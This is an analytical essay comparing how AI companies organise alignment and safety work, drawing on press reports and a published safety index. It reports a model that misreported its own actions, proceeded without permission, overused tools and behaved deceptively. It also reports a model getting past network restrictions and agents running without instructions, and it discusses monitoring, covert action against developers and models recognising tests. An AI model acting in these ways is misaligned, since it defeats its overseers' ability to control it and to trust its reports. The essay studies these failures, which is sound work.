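*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that tests found more deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, and used outside tools when this was unsafe. None of the reported faults involved an attacker. Jain told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization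 and telling users about its work.

Jain also described a trade-off. OpenAI had made progress against "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, but a model that keeps going is also more likely to exceed what the user has allowed. The email agent also overstepped while trying hard to finish its job. Training for persistence may have caused the problem, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI still had to investigate the cause while it continued refining the underlying model.

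This is better evidence that alignment work can stop a launch than Meta's delay of its Muse model, because OpenAI explained what was wrong. The press accounts still omit important details, including failure rates and any threshold, so a reader can't tell whether the model narrowly missed a fixed standard or managers made a judgement after seeing the results. They also leave out whether OpenAI's own staff continued to use the model and which person or committee decided. The three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to several bodies that might have been involved, including the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee, but nothing connects either to this decision.

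Timing and business concerns may also have contributed. A few days earlier, OpenAI had paused much of the work on its most capable models after a different model got around its network restrictions, so announcing a more independent agent then would have been awkward. The faults were also bad for business, which is Zuckerberg's reason for working on alignment, so even a product manager with no interest in alignment might well have held the model back.

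GPT-6 Astra is a harder test because it involves a finding that customers would never notice. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI released the model in September 2026 despite concerns that it was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. Poor monitorability makes every later check of the model less reliable. Together, the two cases suggest that alignment findings carry the most weight when they also describe a defective product.

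OpenAI continued the 6.1 series after shelving the model. By 9 November it had published a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra and was listing GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models.

### Whether alignment researchers should have their own team

Much of the case for separate alignment teams is that they protect time for long-term research. Superalignment was supposed to prepare for systems that did not exist yet, and AuditBench studied deliberately flawed models that would never be sold. Such projects are easy to postpone when a product is late. Chen wrote in his memo on the July reorganization that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. Researchers who have to check each release will have little time left for a question that may take two years to answer.

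The other reason is independence. Aidatumpoint objects that OpenAI's safety staff now report to executives who are also responsible for research. Glaese would have to weigh a bad result against the progress of her own research teams, though she might take it more seriously than any outsider would. The same objection applies to ByteDance's new alignment department, which reports to the head of the company's model laboratory.

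Chen defends the merger by arguing that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Superalignment's history partly supports him. A separate team can write excellent papers that the people training the next model ignore, and it still depends on the rest of the company for computing power. Managing the trade-off Jain described also requires people who work on both sides of it. If one team rewards a model for persistence and another later tries to teach it restraint, they may spend months undoing each other's work. Safety staff within the merged organization reportedly found the problems in GPT-6.1 Astra.

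Chen has the stronger argument on failures that researchers can already measure. The study of automated researchers suggests that removing such failures could become a routine part of training, in which case the work belongs close to the people who train the models. The argument is much weaker for failures that nobody has identified yet. Product teams have no benchmarks for them and no customers complaining about them, and an engineer may spend six months looking for one and find nothing. A company that wants this work done probably has to exempt some people from its launch schedule, whatever it calls them.

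OpenAI has turned to outsiders for part of the independence that its own structure lacks. Paul Christiano, one of the founders of alignment research, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, where he will help its Safety and Security Committee. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and much of their work is what an internal alignment team would do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

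The arrangement still leaves OpenAI with considerable control. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

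## Is the separate alignment team the real difference?

In this table, "probably" marks an inference from the kind of work involved, and "unknown" means that no public source answers the question.

| Company | Who tests a model before release? | Who shapes its behaviour in training? | Who studies whether it might pursue goals of its own? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AI Red Team for some products, product teams for most | Model developers | Unknown, though the superintelligence team names alignment as an aim | Executive officers or their delegates |
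| Google | DeepMind and security staff | Probably DeepMind | AGI Safety & Alignment team | A governance function that Google doesn't name |
| Meta | A combined preparedness, red teaming and alignment team, with AI Security | Meta Superintelligence Labs | The combined team | Chief AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Safety staff under the head of safety systems | Research staff; the alignment researchers' share is unknown | Alignment researchers | Company leaders; a board committee can reverse their decision |
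| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team | Unknown which teams | Alignment science team | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Alibaba | Company staff, team unknown | Probably the Qwen team | Unknown | Unknown |
| ByteDance | Seed's new alignment department (planned) | The same department (planned) | The same department (planned) | Unknown |
| Tencent | Unknown; Zhuque Lab makes suitable tools | Probably the Hunyuan developers | Unknown | Unknown |
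| Baidu | Probably security staff | Probably the ERNIE developers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ant Group | Security staff | Probably the Ling developers | Unknown | Unknown |

A regulator can keep any of the five Chinese companies from opening a chatbot to the public, but no source names a person or committee inside those companies with the same power. Most of the remaining unknowns concern misalignment. The table may therefore reflect what companies disclose as much as how they work.

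### Who decides on a release

The Future of Life Institute compared the Western developers' safety frameworks for its July 2026 index and found several of the people and bodies in the last column. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions, and the chief executive makes the final decision on whether the risk assessment is good enough. If the case for deployment depends largely on the model adding little to the risk that competitors' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects some of the directors, must also approve.

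At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which company leaders can reject. A board committee can reverse the leaders' decisions. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer approves each deployment, and the Director of Alignment and Risk can ask for more tests or safeguards.

None of these rules gives a team of alignment researchers a veto. The frameworks name only one post with "alignment" in its title, and it is at Meta. A company can evidently have an alignment team without giving it power over releases, so claims about alignment teams are mostly about research.

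### What should follow if the claim is right

If a separate alignment team is what distinguishes the Western frontier developers from the Chinese giants, Microsoft and Meta should resemble Alibaba or Tencent in their work on misalignment, whatever their other differences. Google should resemble OpenAI and Anthropic, despite its huge security organization. If the security department were what mattered, Google would do badly, and start-ups that never had such a department would have an advantage.

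Microsoft fits the first account fairly well. Like Tencent, it has a security team that publishes tools for attacking AI systems, and it has published little research on whether its models have goals of their own. Unlike Tencent, Microsoft has a public policy that defines loss of control and gives the decision on releases to its executives. But it added that definition after new laws in Europe and several American states, so regulators may deserve more of the credit than Microsoft's staff.

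Meta is harder to classify because its combined team works on alignment and also tests models before launch. If this counts as an alignment team, poor results at Meta are evidence against the claim. If it doesn't, the same results are evidence for it. It is safer to choose the definition before seeing the results, since someone who chose it afterward could make them fit. In the strict sense, an alignment team is separate from product testing, so Meta belongs with the companies that lack one.

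### Nine companies, six domains

The institute's index is the best available comparison of results, because the same people judged American, Chinese and European companies on the same subjects. Up to 3 June 2026, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents, press reports and a survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the domains closest to their fields. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

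The experts worked from written standards for each grade, but each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. It used the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

The most important domain here is existential safety, which covers a company's preparations for systems that could match or surpass people. The experts considered whether the company has a strategy for controlling such systems, whether it monitors its own models for misalignment during internal use, how much technical safety research it publishes and how much it supports outside researchers.

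| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety papers since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | C+ | B- | 46 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | C+ | C | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | C+ | C | 40 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | D+ | D- | 9 |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F | C- | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | F | C- | 4 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D- | F | 0 |
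| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | 0 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | 0 |

The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI a C in its tables but a C+ for the same score in the text of its full report.

At first sight, the existential safety grades fit the claim. Only the three developers with established alignment teams scored above an F. Meta and Alibaba, one American and one Chinese, both got an F, while Google, which has an enormous security organization, still scored higher.

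### Four more failing grades

Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral also got an F for existential safety. If they had also left model safety to a long-established security department, that arrangement might still explain the grade.

There is no sign that they did. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Z.ai told the institute that it has a Safety Center with at least ten technical staff, who prevent jailbreaks, build classifiers and control what the service does online. This resembles an integrity team's work, but Z.ai is a start-up that makes models, not a platform company that had a fraud department before chatbots. DeepSeek and Mistral are also young model developers, and neither returned the survey that asked about safety teams.

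A company can therefore get an F without housing AI safety in its security organization, and Google, which does house it there, gets a higher grade. This is good evidence that the arrangement doesn't explain the low grades. It is weaker evidence that a separate alignment team explains the higher ones, because the three companies with such a team also differ from the rest in many other ways.

### How much the grade measures the team itself

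According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above the other companies only for their past research and their support for outside researchers. The reviewers found that all three had "no explicit safety strategy". Alignment teams write many of the papers that count as past research, so it is unsurprising that companies with these teams do better on this measure.

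The paper counts have the same problem, though they help show how large the gap is. The three leaders published 114 of the 127 papers. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the AI Lab Watch project, compiled the list up to July 2025. The institute's staff extended it to May 2026 and did their own search for work by xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies, so they may have missed papers, especially ones in Chinese.

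The list also leaves out model cards, the documents that developers publish about a particular model. If DeepSeek's engineers had found reward hacking while training a model and described the fix only in that model's documentation, DeepSeek's count would still be zero. Alibaba's four papers show that a company can do some research on these risks without a separate alignment team, but four papers in about three and a half years is far less than a research programme like Anthropic's.

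Monitoring of internal use is a fairer test, because a company with no alignment papers could still monitor its own agents. OpenAI uses a powerful reasoning model to review its internal coding agents, including their written reasoning and every tool call. Anthropic has promised to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems. Google would add monitoring to high-risk internal uses if it judged the remaining risk unacceptable without it. Meta promises to regularly assess catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't tie these assessments directly to misalignment.

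The institute found no public plan of this kind at Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI or Mistral. Z.ai has no public plan either, but it described one in its survey answers. It reported keeping records of all internal use for at least 30 days, searching them for unexpected actions by AI systems, and monitoring suspicious outputs as they appear. It also reported formal risk management for scheming and situational awareness. Nobody outside the company can check these answers, but they suggest that a start-up whose safety staff work on jailbreaks and classifiers may also look for signs of misalignment.

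### Meta beside Alibaba

Although Meta and Alibaba share an F, Meta did better in other domains: risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. It tested Muse Spark for dangerous capabilities and published a safety framework, while Alibaba has none. None of this required a separate alignment team, so the claim explains only a small part of the difference between the two companies.

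Alibaba scored higher than Meta on current harms, with a C- to Meta's D-. That domain covers benchmark results, privacy, military work and the company's record of incidents. The reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than they had expected, and mentioned a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. Z.ai also got a C-. The two Chinese companies' grades are roughly what one would expect if Chinese companies put much of their effort into the kinds of output their regulator tests. But DeepSeek works under the same regulator and got a D-, so the rules don't guarantee a good result.

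### Companies the index leaves out

The index can't be used to test the claim on half of the ten companies in the comparison, because it does not grade Microsoft, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu or Ant. The institute chose companies mainly by their place on a public leaderboard of models in April 2026 and their continued investment in frontier systems, and also wanted at least one company from each of three continents. Microsoft's absence is especially inconvenient because, if the claim is right, Microsoft is the other American giant that should resemble the Chinese ones.

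Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey. All four got an F for existential safety, but so did Meta and Z.ai, which did answer, so silence may not explain the grades. The missing answers are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know how Alibaba's teams work, because Z.ai's monitoring is known only from its survey response.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. The institute's decision to treat existential safety as a separate domain reflects that concern. However, one of the outside experts argued that alignment is inadequate as a main safety strategy, because a model that flatters a suicidal user or helps a hacker is arguably too well aligned with the person it serves. That objection applies to alignment as obedience to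 the user, but it is weaker against the wider idea of alignment, which also includes the developers' intentions.

### OpenAI's grade and the word "separate"

OpenAI got the same D+ as Anthropic, even though it had dissolved its Superalignment team and closed Mission Alignment before the institute stopped collecting evidence. If a stable, separate team were essential, OpenAI should have scored well below Anthropic.

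OpenAI had kept many people working on alignment. In the survey, it listed groups or projects on interpreting a model's internal workings, the faithfulness of its written reasoning, scheming, oversight and automated alignment research. Some were under Safety Systems and others under Alignment. A month later, OpenAI put both under one vice president. The grades cannot show the effect of that merger, but they do suggest that continuing the research matters more than whether the researchers have a separate team.

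This interpretation also reflects better on Meta and ByteDance, whose alignment staff share a department with other safety staff. Those alignment staff could produce the same kind of research if they had the time, computing power and access to models in training. A separate team is one way to protect those resources, though Superalignment's shortage of computing power shows that it doesn't guarantee them.

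### Results from the models

How models behave is better evidence than grades for research, since a company could write excellent papers and still release a deceptive model. Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that tests models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarizes the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025. Higher scores mean stronger safeguards. Of the models tested, 40% scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60. Only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT families stayed above 80 on every test.

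The models did poorly on MASK, a test of honesty. Four scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent what it can do or what it intends. The models are now about a year old, so these results are more useful for comparing developers than for judging their current products.

They fit the claim for Anthropic and OpenAI but not for Google, which had an alignment team and still fell short of the two leaders on safeguards. A newer comparison gave a similar result. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to get a model to help reliably with chemical, biological or computer attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack that FAR.AI tried. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed.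 The costs for the four models differed more than a hundredfold.

Google has an alignment team and a first-rate security organization, while the institute's reviewers could not find a meaningful safety team at xAI. Their models still fell on the same side of this comparison. Protection against misuse seems to depend on how much work a developer puts into a particular model's safeguards, and Google's newer Argon model may well do better.

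Misuse is arguably the wrong thing to measure, because the claim concerns misalignment. But on the Agentic Misalignment test in Meta's report, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than Meta's Muse Spark, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models had perfect scores. If an alignment team reliably produced better-behaved models, Google's model should have done clearly better than Meta's.

One test is not enough to settle this. A developer who knows a test well can train a model to pass it, and a model may recognize the test and change its behavior. Still, these results are a reason for caution about treating an alignment team as a cause of aligned models. The team may have good ideas that the people who train the product don't use, or don't use yet.

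The most relevant new result for Chinese models comes from CAICT's early 2026 test of agents that run on a user's own device. AI Safety in China reports that the agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This is plausible for companies that have spent years filtering text and much less time on what an agent does. The results are anonymous, so they don't show whether Alibaba's agents did better than Tencent's.

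### Chinese, American and European law

Regulation explains some differences between the companies better than a separate alignment team does. Laws in California, New York and Illinois, some not yet in force, require large developers to describe how they assess a frontier model before releasing it or using it extensively inside the company. The Future of Life Institute found no Chinese law or voluntary technical standard that applies to the existential safety domain. Chinese leaders and official guidance call for keeping AI under human control, but a company that ignores these calls does not risk having its filing rejected.

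An American company thus has reasons that a Chinese company lacks for writing a policy on loss of control. But American law doesn't necessarily produce alignment teams. xAI and Mistral both got an F, though xAI works under much the same laws as Anthropic and Meta, and Mistral comes from the European Union, which has stricter AI rules than the United States. ByteDance announced an alignment department in China although no law required one.

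ByteDance's example also weakens the idea that Chinese content rules leave no room for alignment. The rules probably influence which safety staff a company hires first, but a company with ByteDance's resources can hire the others too, once its leaders decide it needs them.

### Distance from the frontier and founders' aims

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also build some of the most capable models. A company near the frontier has more reason to worry about what its models might do, and usually more money to study it. Meta's argument for releasing Muse Spark relied partly on the model's limited abilities, and a developer of weaker models could likewise argue that it need not prepare for loss of control yet.

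This probably accounts for much of the gap in risk assessment. Mistral was in the index partly as Europe's representative, and the institute kept DeepSeek for one more edition although it had no model in the top ten when the institute chose the companies. Neither was at the frontier then, and testing a model for skills it almost certainly lacks is a poor use of a small staff's time.

Capability does not explain the alignment teams so well, because some of them came before the dangerous models. OpenAI, for example, set up Superalignment for systems that did not exist yet. Money and ambition are apparently not enough to produce a safety team either. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 valued xAI at about $250 billion, yet the reviewers found no meaningful safety team there.

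The founders' aims may matter more than the separate team. Anthropic told the institute that its various safety teams reflect its "mission and origin as a safety research lab". People who start a company because they worry about misalignment will probably set up an alignment team, publish its work and pay attention to what it finds. The team would then be partly a result of what makes the company different, and a rival that set up a similar team without sharing that worry might get much less from it.

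### Open weights

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which release many models with open weights, all got an F for existential safety. Once a company releases a model's weights, it can't monitor what users do with the model or take it back if it turns out to be deceptive. This loss of control is a reason to do more alignment work before release, since good behaviour learned in training remains in the weights until someone trains it away. Some developers may instead conclude that they aren't responsible for safety after release.

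Open weights can't be the main explanation. Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private and got an F. xAI also got an F, and the institute found no deep access for outside researchers there.

Openness also helps alignment research done elsewhere. Along with the finished weights, DeepSeek publishes intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. A university researcher could use these to find out when a bad tendency appeared. Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers cannot do this with Claude or GPT, even with the papers those companies publish.

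### Silence about safety work

Some of the difference may be only in what companies reveal. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. No Chinese company is on that list. Such access gives outsiders evidence that an American company is working on a problem, but they might have no evidence of the same work by an equally careful team in Hangzhou.

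Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, tried to get around the companies' silence by reading job advertisements from Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, reasoning that a company has to reveal its plans to hire the right people. They recorded which companies were recruiting for robotics, coding agents and in-car voice assistants, but gave no count of safety roles. Safety was not one of their subjects, so the missing count isn't evidence that there were no such roles.

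The same advertisements could answer much of the question. A vacancy on the Qwen team to study deception would be stronger evidence than a pledge to set up a safety organization. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese labs asked technical applicants for 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at American labs. Hiring people with less experience might make it harder to find someone who can lead a new alignment group, though it would not stop a company from training its own researchers.

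### Research outside the companies

A Chinese company may also have less need for its own alignment researchers if others do the work. Concordia AI counted 24 Chinese frontier safety groups, of which 19 were outside private companies, most of them presumably in universities and state-backed institutes. A comparison of companies leaves out nearly all of those 19 groups.

State-backed researchers also have some influence over the rules. In March 2026, China's main standards body for AI safety set up a working group under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. According to AI Safety in China, he called for anticipating frontier risks at the group's first meeting. His deputies come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry and a centre that evaluates the security of information technology. An AI researcher is thus in charge of people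 mostly from security, which is nearly the reverse of what happened at Microsoft.

Universities and companies do some of the work together. Tsinghua University and Ant published a security framework for OpenClaw, an agent that spread very quickly in China in early 2026. The emergency team's warnings about OpenClaw covered hidden instructions and malicious plugins, but also agents that misunderstand what the user wants, which shows that security officials can take an interest in failures that involve no attacker.

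A company can get methods from outside research, just as anyone can read Anthropic's papers. But outside research can't easily replace someone who studies the company's next model while there is still time to change it. A professor could retrain and test an open Qwen model, but not an unreleased one that only Alibaba's staff can use. Chinese companies might therefore publish little on alignment because universities do that research, but this doesn't explain as well how the companies would catch a misaligned model before release.

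### Agents that exceeded their limits

Alignment teams have not kept agents fully under control at the companies that have them. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases of agents that acted without instructions, including the one that led OpenAI to pause much of its work. METR also concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

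A company that watches its agents closely will find more misbehaviour than one that doesn't, and may be more willing to report it, so these cases are not evidence that alignment teams make companies less safe. A similar escape at a company without such monitoring might never become public. But the alignment teams did not prevent the incidents, and improving a model's behaviour takes longer than cutting off its network access.

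The immediate repair is security work, and it shouldn't wait for an alignment researcher's explanation. One of the institute's reviewers raised a related objection, that "detection is not prevention", to research into models' internal workings.

The timing of outside safety tests is also a problem. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that these tests finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. A model could therefore work on OpenAI's own systems before any outsider had finished assessing it. OpenAI's internal monitoring reduces the danger, but the alignment researchers can't correct a tendency until someone finds it.

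The companies have also weakened their promises to pause, whether or not they have an alignment team. Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework that it would pause development or deployment if its safeguards weren't ready. The next version said it might, and the latest two contain no such commitment. Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at its highest risk level. OpenAI may now adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause on its own, and promises to delay a model as needed only while it believes it has a significant lead. If its alignment researchers found that a model was dangerous after a competitor had caught up, Anthropic's policy would no longer oblige it to wait.
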